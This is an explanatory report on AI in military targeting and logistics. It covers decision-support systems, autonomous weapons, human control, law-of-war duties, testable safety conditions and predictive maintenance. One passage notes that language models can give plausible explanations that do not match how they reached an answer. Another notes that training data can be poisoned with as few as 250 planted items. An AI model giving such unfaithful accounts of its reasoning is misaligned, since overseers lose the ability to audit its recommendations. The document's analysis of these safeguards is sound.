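# Limits on AI in Military Targeting and Logistics: When Faster Automation Is Safe and Lawful

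## How targeting and military supply work, and where AI enters

Military targeting means deciding what to attack, attacking it and checking the result. Military logistics means keeping one's own forces fed, fuelled, armed and repaired. Armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) in both. The term covers many different kinds of software, and Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that anyone debating its military use should name the particular system, because the faults of one often do not carry over to another. A face-recognition program may do worse on some ethnic groups than on others, while a program that translates intercepted radio calls may flag a harmless local expression as suspicious. Software that forecasts when an engine part will fail has neither fault. Most of these systems, however, learn patterns from large amounts of data and use them to produce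 a prediction, a recommendation or an action.

### The targeting cycle

Military doctrine, the official guidance on how armed forces operate, describes a repeating series of steps called the targeting cycle. The number of steps varies by country. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, condense several national versions into four phases in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*. Allies also define "target" differently. NATO applies the word to areas, structures, objects, people and groups of people, and the United States has entered a reservation because its own definition is narrower.

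To illustrate these phases, suppose an enemy army stores artillery shells in a warehouse on the edge of a town, next to a railway siding and across the road from a bakery.

In the first phase, a commander sets an objective, such as halving the enemy's shelling within a week. Staff officers then work out what the guns depend on, and ammunition storage is one of the main things. They still do this mostly with maps, papers and discussion. Blanchard and Bruun judge AI support at this level to be more an aspiration than a reality, though wargaming software may shape the objectives indirectly.

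The second phase, finding targets and choosing the means to attack them, takes far more labour. Before AI, analysts compared satellite photographs, listened to intercepted calls and read agents' reports until they were confident that the warehouse held shells. They recorded its position, function and surroundings in a file. Colleagues checked the building against a no-strike list of protected places such as hospitals and schools. A board confirmed that an attack would fit the commander's objectives, the law and the rules of engagement (the orders on when a force may fire). Specialists then matched a weapon to the building and estimated how many civilians the blast might reach. Finally, the commander approved a ranked list of targets.

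Software is now used in nearly every part of this process. Palantir, an American data company, sells a platform called MetaConstellation that combines satellite images, radar, acoustic sensors, ship-tracking signals and social media posts. According to Wood and colleagues, who draw on the company's own claims, image models identify vehicles, structures and changes in terrain, language models process text, and users can set rules that trigger alerts. For example, an analyst might set an alert for heavy trucks gathering at a building on a railway line. US forces plan strikes on another Palantir product, the Maven Smart System. Some programs also nominate targets, and at least one American start-up has advertised a chatbot that helps planners choose a munition. Blanchard and Bruun cite commentators who expect AI to improve estimates of civilian harm, for instance by mapping critical infrastructure.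 All these uses depend on accurate, current records. If a program relies on a two-year-old map, it will treat the site of a bakery that opened last spring as empty.

In the third phase, a crew carries out the attack. Traditionally, observers watch the warehouse, confirm that it is the building in the file and look for people nearby. An authorized officer approves the strike and can still call it off. Software can now follow a moving target, show which aircraft or missiles are available and propose an order of attack.

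Some targets appear too suddenly for staff to prepare a full file on them. Suppose six trucks load up at the siding and drive away. Nobody has listed them as targets, so the staff must complete identification, legal checks and approval while the trucks remain in view. The legal standard is the same as for a listed target, but the staff have less information when they apply it. Speed is most valuable to a commander in cases like this, when people also have the least time to notice a mistake.

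The fourth phase is assessment. Analysts study new images to see whether the roof has fallen in and whether trucks still come and go, then advise whether to strike again. Software can compare images from before and after the strike. Investigators may also ask whether the blast hurt anyone in the bakery, which is harder to learn from overhead images. These findings inform the next round of targeting. The phases overlap, and work can return to an earlier one.

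### Supply

The force planning to strike the depot must also keep its own depots stocked, which takes a similar chain of estimates and decisions. The U.S. Air Force's *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026) lists a revised manual on this work, now titled *Sustainment*, which covers medical, financial, legal and contracting services as well as supply. Four central sustainment tasks matter here.

Supply officers used to forecast demand from consumption tables, past operations and units' reports, and add a safety margin. Forecasting software uses the same kinds of records, but planners can rerun it whenever a report comes in or the plan changes.

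Military supply also includes keeping equipment working. Mechanics have long replaced parts at fixed intervals or after a breakdown. With predictive maintenance, which civil airlines adopted first, they use sensor and repair data to replace a part before it fails. For aircraft, Wood and colleagues list the inputs as engine temperatures and pressures, loads on the airframe, exposure to weather, the manufacturer's specifications, old maintenance logs and crews' experience.

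Movement officers used to plan routes with a map and a list of bridge weight limits. A program can compare many more routes than an officer can, and compare them again when a bridge becomes unusable. Drivers and aircrews still make most deliveries, though developers are working on driverless vehicles for the last stretch to the front.

Errors in supply can kill. A missed crack can bring down a helicopter, and a gun crew without shells may lose its position. But the harm falls mainly on the force that made the error, which gives it a strong reason to find and correct the fault. A targeting error can harm outsiders like the people in the bakery, who have no way to make the staff who misread their street correct it. This difference in who is harmed is one reason to judge the two uses of AI separately. They are still connected, because a program that proposes a weapon to use against the depot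 needs data on which weapons are in stock.

### Advice, autonomy and the loop

A decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends an action to a person, who decides. It may describe a situation (which buildings have heavy truck traffic), predict an event (when the shells will move) or prescribe an action (which building to strike first, and with which bomb). Staff can use one in any phase of the targeting cycle.

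An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, selects and engages targets without further human action. It belongs only to the third phase. For example, a commander might send a small armed drone to circle over the siding and dive on any vehicle that matches a stored profile of an ammunition truck. People have chosen the type of target, and the weapon applies that choice to a particular truck at a particular moment. Such weapons don't need AI, and some classifications include landmines.

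If the drone mistakes a bread van for an ammunition truck, it attacks the van unless something stops it. If a decision-support system makes the same mistake, harm follows only if a person believes the output and acts on it. Safeguards for the weapon therefore focus on what people set before launch and how they can stop it afterwards, while the safety of advice depends on whether its users can question, correct or reject it.

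Soldiers and officials usually describe the human role as "in the loop" or "on the loop". With a human in the loop, the system acts only after a person approves each action. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The American Patriot air-defence system can be switched between the two. Blanchard and Bruun point out that it has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage the target that the system has detected and selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages by itself.

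US doctrine on AI in targeting is shifting. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, describes an unpublished April 2026 revision of US targeting doctrine. The revision describes current practice as "human in the loop" and foresees systems in which AI starts an action and a human monitors it. It also says the pace of future war may require complete autonomy. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This can be consistent with the revision's predictions because the official was describing current practice.

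These categories have legal and political consequences, so their vagueness is a problem. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, complains that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The Pentagon's main policy on such weapons, Directive 3000.09, dates from 2012 and centres on how operators use them to select and engage targets. Software that only advises is largely outside that focus. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, members of the House of Representatives have proposed requiring the Pentagon to write guidelines for systems that recommend or materially influence the use of force.

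Commanders tend to treat AI that only advises as safe. In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it*, they distinguish AI that supports the kill chain, the military's name for the sequence from finding a target to striking it, from AI that controls it. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, doubt that the distinction is so clear. Drawing on reports of Israeli practice since October 2023, they argue that decision-support systems now help identify, select and nominate targets, and can displace human judgement in decisions that the law leaves to people.

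One mechanism behind that worry is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output more than its reliability warrants. When recommendations also arrive quickly, an officer may approve each one without weighing it. Blanchard and Bruun call the result a *de facto* autonomous weapon. The commanders' distinction is real, but it can't be verified by inspecting the software, because it depends on whether the officer has enough information, time and authority to change the outcome. That is what "meaningful human control" usually means. Existing US policy uses a looser phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment".

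### Three duties in the law of war

Legal duties stay with people, whatever the machine does. The three that govern attacks appear in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The International Committee of the Red Cross also counts them as customary law, which binds states that have not ratified the treaty, including the United States, Israel and Iran.

Distinction means an attacker may aim only at fighters and military objects, not at civilians or civilian objects. The warehouse is a military object because the army stores shells in it. If the army moved the shells out last week and the town now stores grain there, it is a civilian object and the attacker may not target it.

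Proportionality applies once the target is lawful. The attacker must not strike if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. The law allows some civilian deaths but gives no formula for how many. Someone has to weigh the harm to people in the bakery against the shelling the strike would prevent, which is a judgement about values as much as a calculation.

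The duty to take precautions in attack requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and timing that spare civilians, warn them where circumstances permit, and cancel if the facts change. If the bakery closes at three and the shells will still be there at four, the strike should wait until four. Many forces meet part of this duty through civilian harm mitigation, which uses staff and procedures to map where civilians are before a strike and investigate harm afterwards. The U.S. Air Force added such requirements to its targeting doctrine in May 2026.

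AI makes these duties harder to meet at different points, depending on how it is used. The person who launches an autonomous weapon makes the legal assessment before launch, but a street can fill with people while the weapon is still searching for a target. With decision support, a person makes the assessment after seeing the system's output, and it is hard to say how far they may rely on a probability when the law requires them to consider the particular building on the day of the attack.

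### Bounds

A bound is a limit on what an AI system may do, where it may act, what data it may use, or whose approval it needs. The main kinds appear below, with the depot as the example. Both the depot and the figures are invented.

| Kind of bound | What it limits | In the depot case |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The job the system may do | The program may mark likely ammunition stores; it may not release a weapon |
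| Operating envelope | The tested conditions of use: target type, area, duration, weather, data | The drone may search the siding only, for twenty minutes, in clear weather, for one model of truck |
| Data | The information that may feed the system, and its age | Analysts must add images less than two days old, covering the neighbouring buildings as well |
| Human approval | The steps that wait for a person | A named officer sees the evidence and approves or refuses the strike |
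| Rules with someone to enforce them | What users may do with the system, and what follows a breach | An inspector from outside the unit reads the logs and can suspend the system |

These limits depend on one another. Restricting a program to advice achieves little if the officer who receives the advice has ten seconds to consider it, and an officer with an hour can still approve the wrong building if every image in the file is old. Each limit also has a drawback, so a commander under fire will want to loosen it. For example, fresh images take time to collect, and trucks can escape a narrow search area.

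The argument for relaxing limits on AI is speed, because during a delay the enemy's trucks can leave and its shells keep landing on a force's own troops or towns. But a faster force can also make more attacks in a short time, including some that better information an hour later would have stopped. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that critics raised this objection about AI targeting in general at a hearing in Washington in September 2026. By then the objection was associated with a strike earlier that year on a school in the Iranian city of Minab, which killed an estimated 120 children, though how far AI contributed to that error, if at all, is a separate question.

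Each limit on AI should therefore be judged by whether it lets a force act faster without causing more wrongful harm, and by whether the people working under it still follow it when the war speeds up. Wrongful harm means attacks on the wrong people or places, and attacks that cause more civilian harm than the law allows.

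## The conditions under which AI support is said to be safe

Defenders and critics of military AI largely agree that its safety depends on conditions. Their proposals amount to seven: a narrow task whose output someone can check; a stated and tested operating range; current, traceable data; enough time and information for the reviewer; errors that do little harm or can be reversed; a way to stop the system and continue manually; and records of who decided what. They disagree about whether an army at war can meet all seven at once.

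### One system at a time

Wood and colleagues want people to judge each military program on its own, and they give GAMECHANGER as a low-risk example. The Pentagon built it to search its own large body of policy. It uses a large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, mainly to find relevant documents and conflicting rules. An official then reads the documents and resolves the conflict. A chatbot that summarised the same rules would be riskier, because it might replace a legal term with an everyday synonym and so change what the rule allows.

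The same reasoning applies to targeting. Wood and colleagues note that an intelligence program and a target-nomination program can make identical mistakes, but the nomination program's mistake is much closer to a decision to kill. Accuracy alone therefore can't show that a system is safe enough.

They set aside the circumstances of use, although they expect these to matter more than the system itself. Blanchard and Bruun name three circumstances that raise or lower the risk: the surroundings, the system's connections to other equipment, and the arrangements for authorising its use. A program that marks ammunition stores is more dangerous over a town than over empty desert. The danger also grows if the program can point a gun automatically, or if nobody has settled who may approve its suggestions. Any judgement about safety should therefore apply to one system in one particular use.

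### Bounded autonomy

In *Bounded Autonomy*, the closing chapter of a 2024 book on responsible military AI, Schraagen thinks machine autonomy is bounded in a similar way to human rationality. He borrows the idea of bounded rationality from the economist Herbert Simon, who argued that people have limited memory and attention, so they simplify a problem and settle for a choice that is good enough. By the definition Schraagen starts from, a fully autonomous system would have to keep functioning in its environment, work without help, and set its own goals. Existing weapons do some of this, for a limited time, in surroundings that resemble the simplified model their designers gave them.

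His examples include Phalanx and Goalkeeper, guns that defend ships against incoming missiles. Engineers developed them in the 1970s without AI. Once a sailor switches one on, it fires without further help at objects whose speed and angle of approach fall within limits that operators have set. It does not determine the ship's mission. It can still hit the wrong target while operating within those limits, because it will destroy any friendly object that meets them.

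Schraagen separates "mission autonomy" from "platform autonomy". People exercise mission autonomy when they decide what the system should do and under which constraints. Platform autonomy is what the machine does within those constraints. For example, a commander might tell a drone to search one railway siding for twenty minutes and attack one model of truck. Those instructions are part of the mission, while the choice of a particular truck is left to the platform. Hundreds of people may help set the mission through design, testing, planning and legal review. Schraagen wants the debate to focus more on their work and less on the moment the weapon fires.

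The philosopher Linda Eggert, writing in the same book, objects that control before activation hardly shows that control afterwards is unnecessary. Schraagen replies that if a weapon behaves in ways its users did not intend, its testers should have discovered this before it was fielded. But this reply depends on how good the tests are, and he also writes that surprise is always present in war and that test conditions may not represent the battlefield.

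Bounded autonomy also suits advisory systems less well than weapons, because it limits what the machine does but not how much work it gives the officer who reviews its output. A target-nomination program may stay inside its assigned district, list only the kinds of building it was built to find, and still send an officer 300 nominations in a day.

### Meaningful human control and its critics

Many states say that all weapons should remain under meaningful human control, but they have not agreed on what the phrase means. Schraagen breaks it into three parts: control over what, by whom, and to what end.

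People may want control over each shot, over a switch that stops the weapon, or over the whole process of choosing targets. The engineer Missy Cummings, whose work Schraagen uses, doubts that a human operator who is short of time and overwhelmed with information adds much safety at the last step. For a fixed, well-mapped target, such as a building assigned to a cruise missile, she thinks people can exercise control when they choose the target. For targets that move or appear suddenly, she would replace human control with certification. The weapon's makers and buyers would have to prove through rigorous tests that it performs better than people in similar circumstances and resists cyberattack.

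How strict control should be depends on its purpose. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof warns that a very strict definition of control could backfire. If an operator had to see the whole target area and be able to abort at any moment, armies would have to give up whole classes of guided weapons, and the cruder replacements might kill more civilians. She would treat the existing duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution as the minimum any definition must preserve.

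Eggert goes further, arguing that a person in control may obey the law and still act immorally, or may be deliberately cruel. She also argues that if people can be held responsible for a weapon's mistakes only when they can always intervene, the weapon can't really be autonomous. Schraagen replies that spreading control across many people and institutions restrains any one cruel individual, and that nobody can reasonably expect a sailor to intervene when a missile is seconds away. His first reply assumes accountable institutions, which he concedes a dictatorship lacks. His second works for ship defence but has little relevance to attacks on buildings.

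Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, criticize the looser phrase "human in the loop". Their title, modeled on "greenwashing", is their term for language that makes an automated system sound safer than anyone has shown it to be. They cite a review of over a hundred studies in which people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. They write about decision systems in general, but their questions suit a targeting cell well. A general who promises a human in the loop has answered only the first of them: who is involved, what can they see, when can they intervene, and does their intervention change anything?

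### The seven conditions and how to test them

A narrow task makes errors easier to find. Errors in GAMECHANGER's results are easy to spot because its user can read the document it retrieves. An outsider can test any other program by giving a competent person its output and the original material, and seeing whether that person can tell a right answer from a wrong one without the program's help. A claim that a warehouse probably holds shells passes this test only if the original material includes evidence from another source, such as an agent's report.

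The operating envelope matters because a good test result is evidence only about conditions like those of the test. Schraagen points out that companies tested self-driving cars mostly in sunny California and Arizona. He then imagines a coalition commander deciding whether to use an allied country's system. The experts say they have tested it, but the tests may not have covered this battlefield, and the commander has no time to learn why the system behaves as it does. Schraagen would have testing cover more scenarios, and more realistic ones, as the possible harm increases.

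Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN talks in Geneva that June, warns that armies are fielding systems before anyone has tested them properly. Engineers struggle to formally prove that such software is reliable, so they rely on simulations and trials, which give a partial picture. Data from one war may also be a poor guide to another. To check this condition, an outsider would need a statement of the operating envelope written before deployment, test results for each part of it, and the place and date of actual use. If the army tested a program over desert and then used it over a wooded town, the program does not meet the condition, even if it scored well in testing.

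Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo on American practice, warn that records can be outdated, that enemies can corrupt a model's training data, and that sensors can be fed false signals during an operation. Wood and colleagues cite research in which as few as 250 planted items were enough to compromise a system. Human Rights Watch would also exclude data gathered in violation of human rights, because watching a whole population to prepare a strike raises legal issues beyond whether the strike itself is lawful.

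One way to test whether data are traceable is to pick a recommendation and follow each piece of evidence behind it back to a dated observation. The date on the file is not enough, because a map revised last week may still carry a building label copied from a five-year-old survey. The data fail the test if nobody can say who last looked at the building and when.

Reviewers need time to question a recommendation and a way to check it. Human Rights Watch says the speed and scale of use must stay within "the cognitive capacities of users". It also lists reasons a user may be unable to see how a system reached its answer. The model may produce no readable reasoning, the supplier may keep its methods secret, several linked programs may have contributed, or the army may have provided no training or documents. Rosen and Anderson-Samways would require people to review every AI-generated target carefully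 at every stage of the targeting cycle.

Inspectors can first calculate how much time a reviewer has for each nomination. An officer who receives 40 nominations in an eight-hour shift has at most 12 minutes for each, and with 400 that falls to 72 seconds. Inspectors can then count how often reviewers refuse or change a recommendation. Because a refusal rate near zero may reflect either excellent software or inattentive reviewers, inspectors should also plant known errors during training and see how many the reviewers catch.

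An army can still catch a bad recommendation before anyone acts on it, with little harm done, but it cannot undo a strike. Human Rights Watch therefore rejects the idea that armies can field unproven targeting software and improve it in use. Withdrawing a bad system does nothing for people already killed with its help. An outsider can examine a force's last ten known errors and ask whom each one harmed, how long it went unnoticed, and whether anyone could reverse it. If the force knows of no errors, it has probably not looked for them.

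A way to stop is useful only if people can carry on without the machine. Operators supervise ship-defence guns in operation and can physically disable them. Stopping advisory software means ignoring it, and its users may have lost the skills to work without it. Schraagen cites research on this deskilling and on the finding that better automation leaves people less able to take over when it fails. Rosen and Anderson-Samways expect officers who repeatedly defer to recommendations to lose their ability to make complex assessments. The obvious test is a drill in which the software is switched off for a day without warning, to see how long the staff take to produce a forecast or a target file by hand, and how good it is.

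Records help investigators with what Blanchard and Bruun call the "many hands problem". Designers, commanders and users all shape a system's behaviour, so each can blame another for a mistake. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the chain of command to name one accountable person for each engagement in which AI generated targets or recommended lethal force. They would also keep logs, including the model's written reasoning. But a language model can produce a plausible explanation that doesn't match how it reached its answer, so the memo suggests that buyers require faithful explanations and make suppliers declare the limits of what anyone can interpret. An auditor can test the records by picking one old strike and trying to reconstruct who saw which evidence and when, what they changed, and who approved the attack.

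### Two tasks compared

Suppose a supply officer uses software to forecast how many fuel pumps a truck fleet will need next month, and a targeting officer uses different software to nominate a building for a strike.

| Condition | Forecasting demand for fuel pumps | Nominating a building |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow, checkable task | Easy: next month's orders show the error | Hard: staff need separate evidence of what is inside |
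| Tested operating envelope | Fairly easy in peacetime; planners must retest when fighting changes | Hard: towns, weather and enemy methods vary |
| Current, traceable data | Mostly the army's own stock and repair records | A mixture of images, intercepts and maps of different ages |
| Time and information for review | Usually days, with the records to hand | Hours for a prepared target; minutes for a fleeting one |
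| Cheap or reversible errors | Usually: surplus pumps, or trucks idle until delivery | No, once the weapon hits |
| Way to stop and manual fallback | Return to consumption tables | Refuse the nomination; analysts must still know how to build a file |
| Records of decisions | Ordinary orders and receipts | Detailed logs, often secret |

The forecast is not automatically safe. Wood and colleagues describe a survivor bias in maintenance data: when equipment fails catastrophically, its records may be lost too, so a program learns too little from the worst failures. In war, commanders who expect to lose vehicles within weeks may do only the maintenance that keeps them running, while a program trained on peacetime records goes on recommending full service. The operating envelope is therefore the condition most likely to fail. But the officer will notice any resulting shortage or surplus fairly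 soon, and can keep spare pumps as insurance.

When the target is a building, an army can meet most of the conditions with effort. It can collect fresh images, keep analysts in practice, pay for realistic tests and log every approval. Checking the system's answer remains difficult even after the strike, because an image of a collapsed roof shows that the bomb hit the building but not that the building was a lawful target.

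A strike can't be reversed, so the checks before it have to catch more mistakes than the checks on a parts order do. The staff can only reduce the expected harm beforehand, by choosing a smaller bomb, attacking when the street is empty, or not attacking the building.

### Whether war leaves time for review

Review is the condition that conflicts most with the speed armies want from this software. Human Rights Watch cites ASGARD, a prototype that the British Army tested in Estonia in 2025 and described as cutting the targeting cycle from hours or days to minutes. A reviewer who reread all the evidence would use up much of the time saved.

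Supporters can answer that software also saves time. Blanchard and Bruun acknowledge that it can free people from sorting through intelligence by hand so they can think about harder matters. Suppose analysts used to spend four hours gathering evidence on a building and one hour weighing it. If software cuts the gathering to ten minutes, the commander can keep the full hour for judgement and still finish in 70 minutes instead of five hours. Or the commander can use the time saved to attack more buildings, in which case the reviewers have to divide their hour among all of them.

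Schraagen would move more of the control to an earlier stage, when people are under less pressure. This is a good approach for a fixed target that planners have studied for months, but a weaker one when facts change on the day of the attack. Certification can establish how often a weapon errs across many trials, but someone still has to notice that a family has moved into a target warehouse since it was last photographed.

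A scenario from Rosen and Anderson-Samways shows how haste can make a decision worse even when the software works as intended. Officers have chosen a target and a weapon when they learn that the target is about to move. They ask the system for options using only the aircraft already nearby. It proposes a bomb with a larger blast radius and gives a new estimate of harm to civilians. The commander and a military lawyer must now make a harder decision in less time, weighing the extra danger against the chance that the target escapes.

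The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants decision support to leave legal judgement with people. *Artificial intelligence in military decision-making* (Zhou and Greipl, 2024), co-written by ICRC legal adviser Wen Zhou, proposes constraints on how armies design and use such software, and describes some potential in it as well as risk. *Algorithms of war* (Stewart and Hinds, 2023), also by ICRC advisers, critically examines the claims that the software protects civilians and that a faster tempo is an advantage. The ICRC has since asked for legal review of some of this software. According to Blanchard and Bruun, its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats decision support as a means of warfare when it forms part of a weapon platform, and as a method of warfare when it influences how forces use weapons. Either classification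 would bring it under the duty in Additional Protocol I to review new weapons, means and methods of warfare, but states have not settled whether that duty covers decision support.

The law requires "feasible" precautions, and what is feasible depends on the circumstances, including military ones. Human Rights Watch argues that if an army chooses a method of attack that leaves no time for checking, it can't then use the lack of time as its excuse. The enemy does set the pace when a missile is flying towards a ship, but rarely when the target is a warehouse that has stood in the same place for weeks. Trucks leaving a siding fall somewhere between, because the attacker didn't choose when they would leave but did choose how many other targets to pursue that hour and how many reviewers to employ.

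For fixed targets, an army can probably meet every condition except reversibility, provided it limits the number of targets to what its reviewers can handle. It often can't do so for fleeting targets, though it can partly compensate by tightening other limits, for instance by attacking only one distinctive type of vehicle, and only on open ground away from civilians. Otherwise it has to let some targets go, and supporters of faster targeting are right to take into account that the enemy may use the ammunition in those trucks to kill the army's soldiers.

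Human Rights Watch does not trust armies to make these trade-offs under present rules. It wants an immediate moratorium on using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions", and immediate openness about how armies already use AI in force. The moratorium would last until states had ensured four things:

- systems that contribute to the use of force do not rely on unlawfully gathered, unreliable or inappropriate data;
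- people keep meaningful control over military systems, including over their speed and scale;
- decisions about life and death are deliberate and informed, and not automatic in practice;
- all systems are predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable, and states are open about their uses and effects.

The proposal does not cover forecasts of fuel pumps. It also excludes autonomous weapons, because the organisation wants a separate treaty on those. Its boundary is still hard to draw. A program that translates an intercepted call may supply the decisive evidence for a strike, and it is unclear whether that would make the program the "basis" for the decision. Some systems that learn from data may also be unable to meet the fourth demand, since Human Rights Watch itself says that tests reveal only part of their behaviour. A temporary ban on those systems could therefore become permanent.

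Supporters of the ban can accept that result and argue that an army should not use a program to choose targets if it can't explain or predict the program well enough to meet the law. The stronger objection is that a ban would also stop uses that pass the tests, such as a slow, well-documented search for ammunition stores away from towns. Judging systems one at a time would allow that search, but this approach depends on someone outside the unit being able to inspect the evidence and refuse permission.

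## Logistics: forecasting repairs, planning supply and delivering it

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviews US military logistics. It visits units, reads their records and publishes its findings, though it can only recommend changes. This makes logistics a good area for comparing officials' and suppliers' claims about AI with measured results.

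### From sensor reading to work order

GAO's *Military Readiness* (2022) uses a tyre to compare predictive maintenance with two older methods. A unit can drive on the tyre until it bursts, perhaps damaging the suspension, or replace it every 30,000 miles or three years, whatever its condition. Predictive maintenance combines sensor readings with the history of earlier tyres to estimate when this one will wear out. One aircraft or vehicle may need all three approaches for different parts, and prediction doesn't always require AI.

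The US Air Force predicts component failures with software called the Predictive Analytics and Decision Assistant (PANDA). According to *PANDA*, an explainer from the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center (AFLCMC), the service uses AI to analyse sensor data for signs that a component is degrading. It also predicts failures from records of past ones, a method AFLCMC calls enhanced reliability-centered maintenance. For example, if 6 of every 100 generators that reached 900 flying hours failed before 1,000, a generator that has just reached 900 has roughly a 6 percent chance of failing in the next 100 hours. Sensor data can then distinguish a generator running hot from one of the same age running normally.

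*Enterprise AI for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance*, from the American software company C3 AI, lists autoencoders among the methods the company used for PANDA. An autoencoder is a program trained to compress a set of sensor readings and then reconstruct them. If engineers train it only on readings from healthy components, it reconstructs abnormal readings badly, so a large reconstruction error serves as a warning.

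Ground crew copy the readings from the aircraft after it lands. Software matches them to the part's age and repair history, then estimates the chance of failure within a set period or raises an alert. An engineer reviews the evidence behind the alert. If the engineer agrees, a maintenance manager finds a spare, picks a day and issues a work order, and a mechanic changes the part.

When a mechanic replaces a generator early because of an alert, nobody finds out whether it would have failed. A workshop has to take the old generator apart and record whether parts such as the bearings are worn, which is evidence of whether the alert was right. Without this inspection, which is easy to skip, engineers can't tell a good prediction from an unnecessary replacement.

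Moving the data is also difficult. Navy officials told GAO that they had increased some sensor readings from once an hour to once a second, but ships had limited bandwidth for sending data ashore. Army units did not have enough portable computers to copy data from their vehicles.

### When to replace a part early

A probability of failure doesn't by itself tell a mechanic what to do. The decision also depends on two costs. Let *p* be the probability that the part fails before the next convenient chance to replace it. Replacing it now costs a known amount. Waiting costs, on average, *p* multiplied by the cost of a failure in use. Early replacement is therefore cheaper when:

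*p* > (cost of planned replacement) / (cost of failure in use)

For example, changing a generator on a cargo aircraft at its home base might cost $10,000. If the generator fails at a remote airfield, the air force has to fly out a spare and a repair team while the cargo waits, at a total cost of $100,000. The threshold for replacing the generator early is therefore 10,000 / 100,000, or 10 percent. At a 15 percent chance of failure, waiting costs $15,000 on average, so the mechanic should replace the generator. At 4 percent, waiting costs $4,000 on average, so the generator should stay.

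This rule assumes that a generator that survives the period costs nothing more. If mechanics plan to fit a new one next month anyway, replacing it today wastes only a month of use, so a much smaller risk of failure justifies the work. A wartime mission can raise the threshold. If the aircraft has a mission tonight that its commander values at $30,000, grounding it raises the cost of planned replacement to $40,000 and the threshold to 40 percent, even though the generator's condition hasn't changed. A person has to decide how much the mission matters, even if a program can estimate the generator's chance of failure.

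False alarms can erase the savings because most parts are healthy at any given time. A fleet might have 1,000 generators, ten of which will fail this month. Suppose a program detects nine of the ten but also flags 5 percent of the healthy ones, or about 50. Only 9 of its 59 alerts, or 15 percent, are correct. Replacing all 59 generators still saves money at the costs above, because the replacements and the one missed failure cost $690,000, compared with $1 million for letting all ten fail. If the program instead flags 10 percent of the healthy generators, the total rises to about $1.18 million, more than the air force would spend without the program.

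Even in the profitable case, mechanics would remove about 50 good generators to find nine bad ones, so they might reasonably lose faith in the program. Similarly, GAO reports that the crew in the Navy's first shipboard demonstration did not act on the maintenance prompts, partly because some of the algorithms were wrong. The Navy corrected the algorithms and coached the crew, who then acted on more of the prompts. The crew's initial scepticism spared them unnecessary work that automation bias would have led them to do, and it did little harm because they had time to inspect the equipment themselves.

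For parts whose failure can kill, the rule sets thresholds too low for most models to use. If a $10,000 part could bring down a $50 million helicopter, the threshold is 0.02 percent, or one in 5,000, and counting the crew's lives would lower it further. To be 95 percent confident that the risk was below that level, engineers would need to see about 15,000 such parts get through the period without a failure. They rarely have that much data, and no sensor detects every crack.

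Inspections at fixed intervals give mechanics a chance to find faults the model has missed. Officials from the military services told GAO that keeping up preventive work was especially important for safety-critical parts, and that anyone extending an interval had to be sure of the analysis. Prediction can add warnings between inspections, but skipping an inspection because the model gave no alert would be a mistake.

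### What the services adopted and measured

The Pentagon issued its first policy on predictive maintenance in 2002. Twenty years later, GAO found that the services had mostly run pilot projects and did not regularly replace parts based on forecasts. The Army had fitted sensors to all its Apache and Black Hawk helicopters, but it did not regularly use predictions to postpone scheduled work or replace parts on any of its aircraft. Some Army officials still considered the method somewhat experimental.

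The services did report successes. These four come from GAO's review, and all are the services' own figures.

| Reported result | What someone could count | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Army: four serious aircraft accidents avoided | Faults found before failure | Whether each fault would have caused an accident |
| Marine Corps: 32 percent less downtime for amphibious assault vehicles after 18 months | Time out of service | Whether other changes also helped |
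| Navy: about 80 percent fewer episodes of pilots impaired by poor oxygen supply, pressure loss and similar problems | Reported episodes | How much of the fall came from the new tool |
| Air Force: $1.2 million avoided on eight C-5 cargo aircraft in under two years | 84 hours of unscheduled maintenance eliminated | How the hours became dollars |

The Air Force figure works out to more than $14,000 per hour of maintenance. Mechanics' wages alone wouldn't be that high, so the estimate must include other costs, such as parts or lost flying time. The estimate may be right, but readers can't check it without knowing what the Air Force included.

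The Navy and Marine Corps results are more persuasive because they concern actual events. Impaired-pilot episodes across several types of Navy jet had risen from 13 in fiscal year 2010 to 165 in 2017, and the Navy introduced its predictive tool in 2019. But a before-and-after comparison can't separate the tool's effect from the effects of anything else that changed in those years. A stronger test would give the tool to some squadrons first and compare them with similar squadrons that don't have it yet.

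GAO found that the services generally had no measures designed for this purpose. Army officials said they could see the benefits but lacked the metrics and historical data to show cause and effect. The Navy had gone furthest, aiming to cut unplanned repairs on its F/A-18 jets from 40 percent of maintenance in 2021 to 20 percent in 2025. But a squadron could also lower that percentage by replacing many healthy parts on schedule, so the target is useful only alongside figures for cost and for how many jets can fly.

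Of the 16 recommendations in its 2022 review, GAO listed nine as implemented and seven as open in January 2026. Each service had put someone in charge of predictive maintenance. Six of the open recommendations were for the Army, the Air Force and the Marine Corps to complete plans for evaluating predictive maintenance and procedures for monitoring its results. The Navy had completed both for its own ships and aircraft. The Army expected its first formal predictive maintenance programmes in fiscal year 2027.

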